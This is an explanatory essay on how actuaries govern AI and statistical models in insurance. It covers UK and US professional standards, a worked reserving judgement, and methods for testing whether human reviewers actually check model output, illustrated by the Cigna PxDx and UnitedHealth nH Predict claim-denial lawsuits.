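The actuary recommends model 3, although three others are more accurate. She rules out models 1 and 4 because the committee could not understand them as well as it understands the GLM. She prefers model 3 to model 2 because understanding it depends less on explanatory tools, which are approximations with their own flaws.

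This choice is defensible, but the rankings don't show how much accuracy the insurer gives up. If model 1 would reduce pricing errors by only 1% compared with model 3, the insurer loses little by rejecting it. If it would reduce them by 20%, rejecting it for a model that is easier to explain to a committee means many customers will pay the wrong price. The actuary should record the difference in accuracy as well as the ranking.

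After an insurer adopts a model, actuaries often correct its results by hand. The FRC calls a change to the output an out-of-model adjustment. For example, adding 3% to every price because repair costs have risen is quick and sensible. But if the insurer later subtracts 2% for safer cars and adds 4% for theft, it may no longer know how well the prices would fit without the corrections. The FRC suggests that when a model's adjustments are large or numerous, the actuary should consider changing the model, restricting its use or abandoning it.

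People find it hard to withdraw a model they have spent a year building, so it helps to set the conditions for withdrawal in advance. In one FRC example, an insurer estimates reserves with a neural network, a model made of many simple connected calculations, and later lets it update itself as new data arrives. The actuary sets a range of acceptable results and the triggers for stopping the updates, and keeps records that allow a return to an earlier version. A motor insurer might decide to withdraw a pricing model if claims exceed the forecast by 5% for two quarters running. The insurer should also name the manager who can withdraw the model, and keep the previous one ready so that its website can continue to quote prices.

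### What professional standards require when AI is used

The FRC's *TAS 100* (2023) applies to every member of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries who does technical actuarial work for UK operations. It has no separate rules for AI. Actuaries must understand the models they use, make sure they are fit for purpose and identify any material bias, where "material" means large enough to influence the decision of someone relying on the work. They must also justify their material judgements, consider credible alternatives and, when a decision will last for some time, identify what should prompt them to review it. Their records must let a technically competent reviewer assess the judgements.

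The 2024 guidance, which is persuasive but not compulsory, applies these rules to AI. An actuary can understand a complex model indirectly, for instance by changing one input at a time and watching the output. If she still cannot understand the model, she may be unable to comply with TAS 100 and should reconsider using the model. In the FRC's example of the neural network that estimates reserves, the actuary arranges for one reviewer who knows reserving and another who knows machine learning.

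Actuaries do not have to give every assumption the same attention. To illustrate proportionality, the FRC's *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2025) describes a life insurer with very little exposure to illness, whose actuary reviews the illness assumptions only every three years. But it also describes changes to bonuses that are too small to matter to the company but may still matter to the policyholders who receive them. Similarly, a £60 pricing error for each of 500 drivers totals £30,000, which is very small in an insurer's accounts, but the £60 may matter to each driver.

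In the United States, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* (ASOP 56) has covered modelling since October 2020. It is more lenient about models that the actuary cannot fully examine. If someone else built the model and its workings are hard to obtain or understand, the actuary should disclose how far she relies on it and make a reasonable attempt to gain a basic understanding of it, including its purpose and the inputs that affect it most. The standard is also less strict about records. An actuary only "should consider" preparing documentation, but a formal report should disclose the model's purpose and its known material weaknesses.

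The American Academy of Actuaries' *Actuarial Professionalism Considerations for Generative AI* (2024), a non-binding discussion paper, treats generative AI as a model under ASOP 56. It warns that actuaries who are unqualified to do a job without AI are probably unqualified to do it with AI. It also asks whether a check might miss the same errors as the tool, as when one AI validates another, and suggests keeping a record of prompts and responses. It adds that a model should be able to decline to answer. For example, a system for grading cracks in buildings should not grade a photograph of an elephant.

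The International Actuarial Association has published three papers on AI. According to its announcement, *IAA Papers to Support Responsible AI in Actuarial Practice*, one covers governance, including managing risks after an AI system goes live. The testing paper covers how to divide data between building and checking a model, and how to assess fairness, accuracy and robustness throughout the model's life. The third covers documentation, which should be in proportion to the risk, so that reviewers can understand a model and the insurer can keep operating it.

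Dave Dillon, president of the Society of Actuaries, wrote in a Society of Actuaries Research Institute bulletin (2026) that AI is a tool, "not an author of record". The people who use it remain responsible for checking and communicating the result. According to its disclaimer, the bulletin's articles are not official positions of the Society. Dillon's principle establishes who is responsible for a reserve, but that person may sign without having contributed anything, like the underwriter who approves refusals in 40 seconds.

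Most of these documents are recent, and several related ones are changing. The FRC's *General Technical Actuarial Standards (TAS 100) and Technical Actuarial Guidance (TAG)*, which lists guidance from May 2026, still gives the 2023 standard and the 2024 guidance on models as current. The US has no actuarial standard specifically for AI, as Hulme notes in *Professionalism in the Age of AI*. The Actuarial Standards Board's *ASB Approves Third Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 41* invited comments until June 2026 on new rules for actuarial communications. Its *ASB Annual Report 2025* mentions a proposal to revise ASOP 43, which covers estimates of unpaid claims. In Australia, the Actuaries Institute published a technical paper, *Considerations for AI adoption*, in August 2026.

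### Why relying on AI differs from relying on a colleague

An actuary who uses a colleague's estimate usually knows how the colleague trained and can ask what they did, and both answer to a professional body. In the American Academy of Actuaries' *Q&A* (2024), Matt Wininger, who chaired the task force behind the discussion paper, says that actuaries must evaluate AI output differently from another competent professional's results. An AI tool may lack the context to detect that its answer doesn't suit the assignment, and its training data may end before an important event, such as a court ruling that doubles injury awards. The supplier may also change the tool without the actuary's knowledge.

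A clear explanation is also weaker evidence that an answer is right when it comes from an AI tool, which can be just as fluent when it is wrong. Wininger prefers to compare the tool to a consultant who uses a proprietary model. The actuary would run cases with known answers, vary the inputs and check that the model reports an error when it should. A supervisor can't do any of this if an employee consulted a chatbot on a phone without telling anyone.

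The passage in ASOP 56 that mentions "a vendor or colleague" is about models that other people built, not a colleague's professional opinion.

One advantage of AI over a colleague is that an actuary can give it the same task 20 times. Simon Hatzesberger and Iris Nonneman did this for the Society of Actuaries Research Institute's bulletin, asking five language models to extract capital ratios, discount rates and financial strength ratings from three insurers' annual reports. Two of the models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, made no mistakes. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was right on only 66.7% of the ratings tasks, which is what it would score if it got the same insurer wrong every time. An actuary can check a tool's consistency by repeating a task, but still needs the right answers to check its accuracy.

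### A reserve when claims settle faster

An insurer has paid £60 million in claims for one year's accidents. Based on earlier years, its model assumes that 60% of the final cost has been paid by this point. The estimated final cost is therefore £60 million ÷ 0.60 = £100 million, and the reserve is £40 million.

The actuary has evidence that the claims department now settles claims faster, and that the £60 million is 66% of the final cost. She therefore estimates the final cost at £60 million ÷ 0.66 = £90.9 million, which leaves a reserve of £30.9 million. Raising the percentage by six points has cut the reserve by £9.1 million, or nearly a quarter.

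She can't tell from the payments alone which figure is right, because £60 million fits both an expensive year with the usual speed of payment and a cheaper year with faster payment. She needs other evidence, such as how many claims the department has closed and how long each took. This evidence can also mislead her if the department has sped up only small claims, because the number of closed claims will then rise by more than the share of the money paid.

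She should also consider who wants the change. Cutting the reserve adds £9.1 million to this year's profit before tax, and under TAS 100 actuaries are expected to consider whether an assumption has been adjusted to reach a desired outcome. One check is to imagine equally good evidence that payments had slowed, so that only 54% had been paid. The final cost would then be £111.1 million, and the reserve would have to rise by £11.1 million. If she would have asked for more proof before making that increase, she should ask for more before making the cut.

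A record of the judgement might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model's estimate | 60% paid, final cost £100m, reserve £40m |
| Actuary's estimate | 66% paid, final cost £90.9m, reserve £30.9m |
| Evidence for the change | Closure rates and settlement times compared with earlier years, with dates and sources |
| Evidence against it | The faster settlement may be mostly in small claims |
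| Alternative considered | 63% paid, final cost £95.2m |
| Effect | Reserve falls and profit rises by £9.1m |
| Responsibility | Names of the actuary and the reviewer, with the date |
| Test | Payments over the next year of £15m on the old pattern or £11.8m on the new one |
| Reasons to review early | A new backlog, or a change in claims staff or settlement policy |

Actuaries can test the two payment patterns against next year's payments. On the old pattern, the insurer will have paid 75% of £100 million by next year, so it should pay another £15 million. On the new pattern, it will have paid 79% of £90.9 million, or £71.8 million, so it should pay another £11.8 million. The FRC's *TAS 200* (2024), the UK's insurance standard, expects actuaries to make this kind of comparison at the next valuation and to explain any material difference.

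Suppose the insurer then pays £12.2 million. How much this supports the actuary's judgement depends on how far payments usually stray from the forecast. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £1 million, this payment is about 47 times as likely on the new pattern as on the old one. If the standard deviation is £3 million, it is only about 1.5 times as likely, so she has learned very little.

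A payment of £15 million would not necessarily prove her wrong either. If the department speeds up again and has paid 82.5% of £90.9 million by next year, the payments will also come to £15 million. She should therefore forecast the number of claims closed as well as the amount paid, and write down both forecasts before the year begins.

Changing the payment pattern is the better choice here because it produces a new forecast that she can check against actual payments. If she instead leaves the 60% alone and subtracts £9.1 million from the model's result, this year's reserve is the same, but the model will keep forecasting payments of £15 million.

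### Whether expert adjustments improve forecasts

The best-known evidence on adjustments comes from forecasts of product sales. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies whose staff adjusted the output of forecasting software. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones, which suggests that staff were too optimistic about sales.

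An actuary should be cautious about applying this to reserves, because sales forecasters learn the result within weeks or months. But the pattern is plausible. People probably make large adjustments when they know something specific, as with Meehl's broken leg, and small ones because they feel they ought to contribute. On that reasoning, moving from 60% to 66% after studying the claims department's records is easier to defend than moving to 61% on a hunch. For an insurer, though, an optimistic adjustment lowers the estimated cost of claims, so the £9.1 million cut deserves particular suspicion.

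Direct evidence from reserving is much weaker. The consultancy Barnett Waddingham trained a neural network on hundreds of tables of past claims and concluded that human actuaries still did better. It reported a correlation of about 40% between the network's predictions and the actual results, and compared this with its hope that a new graduate's work will bear some resemblance to the final answer at least half the time. The two figures are not comparable, because correlation does not measure how close predictions are to the results. A model that always predicted twice the true cost would have a perfect correlation, but its predictions would be unusable without correction. The consultancy also found that the chain ladder, the standard method of projecting past payment patterns forward, tended to do better than the network, but this is evidence about simple models, not human judgement.

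Another proposal is to use machine learning as a second opinion. Yulia Nechay and Ben Zickel, of the vendor PredicTri, suggest in the same Society of Actuaries Research Institute bulletin that actuaries keep their usual process and run an independent model on the same data. A large difference would prompt actuaries to look for hidden assumptions or errors in the data, which seems useful. Nechay and Zickel also think agreement can increase confidence and may reduce review work. Relying on agreement is riskier, because two models that learn from the same payments can make the same mistake. In the reserving example, both might give £100 million because neither has any information about the faster settlement.

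An insurer can collect better evidence on whether actuaries' adjustments improve forecasts by recording the model's unadjusted forecast beside the actuary's. Suppose that over 40 adjustments the model's forecasts of next year's payments were wrong by £2.0 million on average and the actuaries' by £1.7 million, a 15% reduction. If 30 of the 40 adjustments reflected the same change in the claims department, the insurer has tested far fewer than 40 separate judgements. The insurer will also need years to learn whether the adjustments improved the estimates of final cost.

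### Whether actuaries should lead AI governance

Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Why actuaries are uniquely positioned to lead AI governance*, argues that actuaries should oversee AI across the whole organisation because they already manage long-term risks, test models for bias, explain the results to boards and regulators, and follow a professional code. These are real qualifications, since keeping a record like the one in the reserving example is ordinary actuarial work. Many of the data scientists who build an insurer's other models have no professional body that could discipline them for leaving it out.

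The profession also stands to gain from the claim. In Baker's *Addressing AI Risk in the Industry* (2026), the vice chair of the European actuarial association's data and AI group calls AI an opportunity to enlarge the profession's responsibilities and expand its influence. Hulme's article in the American Academy's magazine includes a prediction that actuaries will have a leadership role, and members' worries about competition from technology and non-actuaries. This interest doesn't make the claim wrong, but none of these articles compares insurers where actuaries lead AI governance with insurers where others do.

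The skills that the profession cites also cover only part of AI governance, which includes cyber security, privacy and what a chatbot may tell a customer. Most actuaries have no special training in these areas. An actuarial qualification does not guarantee good judgement about data either. In the survey by Lo and colleagues, answers from the group that included actuaries varied as widely as those from the underwriters.

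The case for actuaries taking the lead is strongest in pricing and reserving, because they know how claims develop and, in the EU, the actuarial function already has legal duties in these areas. Even there, an actuary who built a model should not approve it. The FRC's guidance recommends separating the people who validate a model from those who develop it, and for a complex AI model the validators should include someone who knows machine learning better than the actuary does.

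## Checking whether the human review works

An insurer that tests its models should also test the people who review their output. The easiest figure to obtain is the override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers replace the model's output. A low rate is hard to interpret on its own, because it could mean that the model is accurate or that nobody reads the files.

### Why the override rate proves so little

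As in the break-even formula, *p* is the model's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate. Adding the overrides of wrong outputs to those of right ones gives

override rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Suppose a model is wrong on 4% of applications. A careful underwriter catches half of the errors and never changes a right answer, so her override rate is 0.04 × 0.5 = 2%. A colleague who doesn't read the files overrides 2% of them at random. Over 10,000 applications, each overrides 200 decisions, but all 200 of hers were wrong, compared with about 8 of his.

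| | Careful underwriter | Random underwriter |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 200 | 200 |
| Errors corrected | 200 | 8 |
| Right answers spoiled | 0 | 192 |
| Errors remaining | 200 | 584 |

With no review, 400 errors would remain, so the random underwriter increases the number of errors. His detection rate equals his false override rate, which means his overrides are unrelated to whether the model is wrong.

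A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If the careful underwriter's rate falls from 2% to 1%, the model may be making half as many errors, or she may be missing half of the errors she used to catch.

The override rate is more useful when the insurer knows the model's error rate, *p*, from another source. Each override corrects at most one error, so the detection rate is at most the override rate divided by *p*. If the model is wrong on 10% of cases and reviewers override 2%, they catch at most a fifth of its errors. A low override rate can therefore show that a review is failing, but it can't show that a review is working.

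### Seeded errors

An insurer can test the detection rate most directly with seeded errors, which are cases with known wrong outputs placed among real cases. For example, the insurer could take an old application it rightly accepted, change the name and dates, and attach a recommendation to refuse. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not which files are tests. The insurer must also make sure that a seeded refusal never reaches a customer.

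The test needs a fair number of cases to be precise. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals for four tests, each with a result of 60%.

| Seeded errors | Caught | Likely range for the true detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

Ten cases are far too few to judge one person's work. But a small test can be enough if the insurer only needs to rule out a very poor review. In the earlier example of 10,000 uncertain applications, the review had to catch 23% of errors to cover its cost. Catching 12 of 20 errors in a test would show that it catches more than 23%.

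Seeded errors must also resemble the model's real ones. The workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment spotted 82% of mistyped figures, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply a definition. An insurer that seeded only typing errors would conclude that such reviewers catch 82% of the model's errors. If four-fifths of the real errors involved definitions and the rest were typing errors, the reviewers would catch about 41%. Seeding too many errors can also distort the result, because reviewers may become more alert when mistakes are common.

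Someone who overrides every recommendation would catch all 100 seeded errors, so the insurer also needs cases where it knows the model's output is right. It needs many more of these than seeded errors to measure the false override rate, which is the share of right outputs that reviewers override. If the model is wrong on 4% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, the review reduces the total number of errors only if the false override rate is below 2.5%. Two wrong overrides in 100 right cases would be consistent with a true rate from 0.5% to 7%. Even 20 in 1,000 would leave a range of 1.3% to 3.1%, so the insurer still couldn't be sure that the review reduces errors.

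### A blind second review

In a blind second review, another person decides a random sample of real cases without seeing the model's output or the first reviewer's decision. This tests reviewers on the errors the model actually makes and estimates how often it makes them. The sample must include cases where the first reviewer agreed with the model, because those contain the errors the first reviewer missed.

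The main difficulty is that the second reviewer makes mistakes too. Suppose the insurer samples 500 yes-or-no decisions, of which the model got 20 wrong, and the second reviewer is wrong on 5% of cases, independently of the model. She will disagree with the model on about 43 cases, and the model will be right in about 24 of them. The insurer therefore needs a third person to settle the disagreements, preferably with new evidence such as a call to the applicant's doctor, because without it all three people may believe an applicant who lied about smoking.

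A second review also takes a lot of work and measures detection imprecisely. If the sample contains only 20 model errors and the first reviewer corrected ten of them, that reviewer's true detection rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Seeded errors give a more precise figure for less work, but a second review shows whether the insurer is seeding the right kind of error.

### Time, later results and appeals

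Time per case is easy to measure, because the software already records when a reviewer opens and closes each file. A very short time can show that a proper review was impossible. If a medical report takes three minutes to read and most approvals take 20 seconds, reviewers approved most cases without reading it. A long time is much weaker evidence that the review was proper, because the reviewer may have been answering email. A record of which documents each reviewer opened is more informative, though it can't show that they understood them.

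Insurers can also compare outcomes when reviewers override the model with outcomes when they accept its output. Suppose underwriters accept 200 applicants whom the model would have refused, and refuse 200 whom it would have accepted. The insurer can eventually compare the first group's claims with their premiums, but it never observes the second group's losses because it did not insure them. An underwriter can therefore keep refusing good applicants without the mistake appearing in the claims data.

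An insurer could accept a small random share of the applicants whom underwriters would refuse, and see what their claims cost. It might do this for modest motor policies but not for chemical plants. Where the law allows, it could also skip the review for a random share of referrals and compare the results with those of reviewed cases. That would measure the effect of the review directly, although in life insurance the results might take years.

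Reversals on appeal are limited evidence of how often decisions are wrong, because few customers appeal and those who do are not typical. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, gives figures for Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide the federal health benefits of older and disabled Americans. In 2023, these insurers denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of the appeals.

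If 80% of appeals succeed, they overturn just under 10% of all denials. The share of denials that were wrong could then range from about 10%, if every unappealed denial was right, to about 98%, if every one was wrong. Appeal data can't narrow that range without an assumption about the patients who did not appeal. A reversal also does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, because the patient's doctor may have sent new evidence with the appeal.

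### Cigna's PxDx

Two American lawsuits show what happens when nobody outside the insurer has these measurements. Both began in 2023, before California's SB 1120 and similar state laws took effect.

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a system that the health insurer Cigna used for common, inexpensive tests and treatments. It compared the code for the procedure with the diagnosis codes and other criteria in Cigna's coverage policy. Cigna could pay automatically if they matched. Otherwise, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who could sign the denial. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admits using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

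*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) reported that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* gives a figure of more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That would be about 100 hours for all of Cigna's doctors combined. "We literally click and submit," said a former Cigna doctor, who put the time for 50 claims at ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each.

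Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It replied more fully in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that gives both sides' accounts. Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, that PxDx speeds up payment of valid claims, and that its doctors checked the procedure, the diagnosis, the policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It argues that the doctors could work quickly because the policies already reflected the medical evidence. It also says that patients received the reason for the denial and instructions for appealing.

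This is a reasonable defence of the rule but a weak defence of the review. If the doctor only compared the codes with the policy, they repeated what the software had already done. A doctor who opened the patient's record could add something, for instance by finding that the clinic had entered the wrong code. Appeals are a poor substitute when the sums are small. Consumer Action (2023), summarising ProPublica's report, says the procedures typically cost a few hundred dollars and that, according to former employees, Cigna knew many patients would pay rather than appeal.

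Six patients sued Cigna on behalf of everyone in their position. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because, as Courthouse News reports, the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. It also dismissed three of the patients from the case because, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, they lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

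The other three plaintiffs could still argue that Cigna had breached its duty to them under the federal law on employee benefits, and two of them could also argue that it had competed unfairly under California law. The judge thought that accepting a review in which a medical director just "pushes the button" would conflict with the plan's plain language. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the judge did not find that Cigna's doctors had done this.

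By August 2026, the two sides were still taking testimony, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Another patient left the case that month under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two, only one of whom has the California claim. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed that the patients ask by 29 October for permission to represent a larger class, with Cigna's response due in January 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

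The court could check whether doctors really reviewed the claims by looking at the system's records of how many denials each doctor signed at once, how long it took and whether anyone opened a patient's file. The share of flagged claims that doctors chose not to deny would also help. If it was close to zero, either almost every flag was right or the doctors caught almost none of the wrong ones.

Independent doctors could check whether the denials were wrong by examining the full medical records for a random sample. If they judged that the treatment was medically necessary in 40 of 400 cases, the true share would probably be between 7% and 13%, or roughly 22,000 to 40,000 of the 300,000 reported denials. The results of these two tests could easily differ, because Cigna may have broken a promise of individual review even if nearly every denial was right, and a doctor who reviewed each case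 carefully could still have followed a bad policy.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict estimates how a patient will recover in a skilled nursing facility, where people go for daily nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. Its estimates include the length of stay, the patient's likely progress and the help they will need afterwards, based on similar patients in the past. naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020, uses it when reviewing stays for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans.

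The lawsuit's lead case is that of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. According to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let nH Predict, rather than doctors, decide when to stop paying. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. Potter adds that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

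UnitedHealth Group disputes this account in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all doctors, who judge each patient individually under Medicare's rules. UnitedHealth says only these doctors deny care, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict.

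Even by UnitedHealth's own account, the prediction can affect what happens to a patient. Care coordinators use it to help choose when to review a stay, though UnitedHealth says they set the schedule by their own clinical judgement. A coordinator might schedule a review for day 15 if the model predicts 17 days, and for day 23 if it predicts 25. The patient with the shorter prediction then faces a possible denial eight days earlier, even if the doctor never sees the prediction.

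The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, though people often repeat it as the model's error rate. At a 0.2% appeal rate, 1,000 denials lead to two appeals and, on average, 1.8 reversals. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the other 998 denials were right. The figures also measure the final decision of the whole process, not the accuracy of the predicted stay.

Stronger evidence comes from a US Senate investigation. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the reviewing company naviHealth and the model nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, the increase could come from naviHealth's staff or procedures rather than the model.

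Comparing types of facility could help to separate the two. naviHealth also reviews stays in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict. If denials rose as much there as in skilled nursing facilities, the model was probably not the main cause. If they rose much more in skilled nursing facilities, the case against the model would be stronger. The court refused the plaintiffs' request for documents on policies and practices in the other facilities because nH Predict is not used there, but that is why the comparison would be useful.

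In February 2025, the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It kept those based on the insurance contract, which told customers that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how it evaluates and pays the reviewers, and how its internal AI board oversees the tool. UnitedHealth does not have to provide the source code or data. The judge expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

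The case was still some way from trial in the autumn. In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), dated 10 August, UnitedHealth asked to change its formal answer to the lawsuit. According to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September, the judge agreed and gave the company seven days to file the new version. The plaintiffs had until 14 October to name their experts, and the two sides had to submit a joint proposal for extending the other deadlines.

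An experiment could test whether the doctors rely on the model. Suppose UnitedHealth gave them 400 old files and randomly assigned a short predicted stay to half and a long one to the other half. If the doctors ended coverage in 50% of the first group and 35% of the second, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance. If the doctors never see the prediction in their normal work, the experiment should vary the date of the review instead. Independent doctors should also examine a random sample of past denials, including those that patients did not appeal.

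The 1% target also needs closer examination. If it applied to each patient, it would leave almost no room for clinical judgement, because 1% of a predicted 17-day stay is about four hours. If it applied to the average across many patients, coordinators could extend one stay and shorten another, but they would still have a reason to keep the average close to the prediction. Records of which staff were disciplined, and for what, would show how the target worked in practice.

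### What to do when a review fails

An insurer should decide what counts as failure before it tests the human review, or it will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. If the review fails, the right response depends on why it failed.

If reviewers are competent but see the wrong cases, the insurer should change its referral rules. It should stop referring groups of cases in which the model is so accurate that reviews create more errors than they correct, and send reviewers more of the doubtful cases.

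If reviewers miss errors they could have found in the file, the insurer should redesign the review. It might remove a countdown, link the model's claims to the documents or ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the recommendation. It should then repeat the test with some reviewers still using the old design, to see whether the new one made the difference. An increase from 30 to 60 errors caught out of 100 seeded would be clear evidence of improvement, but an increase from 55 to 60 could easily be luck.

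An insurer should **suspend the model** if its errors do serious harm and no review the insurer has tested catches enough of them. Some automation can continue. For example, a health insurer could let the software keep approving claims and send every other claim to a doctor who sees the patient's record but not the software's recommendation. If reviewers caught far fewer wrongful denials than the insurer had told a regulator, it should also re-examine past denials without waiting for customers to appeal.

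Finally, some human reviews do not reduce errors. Suppose reviewers catch 3 of 100 seeded errors and wrongly change 2% of correct answers. If the model is wrong on 4% of 10,000 cases, reviewing them all at £15 each would cost £150,000, correct about 12 errors and create about 192. The insurer should drop the review if redesigning it does not help, the model's own error rate is acceptable and the law does not require human review.

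The insurer should then tell customers and regulators that software makes the decision. This may embarrass an insurer that has advertised human review, and it may bring legal duties that the insurer had avoided, such as having to offer human intervention in the EU and UK. But customers who know that nobody has read their file have more reason to ask for a review. The £150,000 would pay for 2,500 of these requested reviews at £60 each, which is about two hours of a reviewer's time per customer at the same hourly cost.
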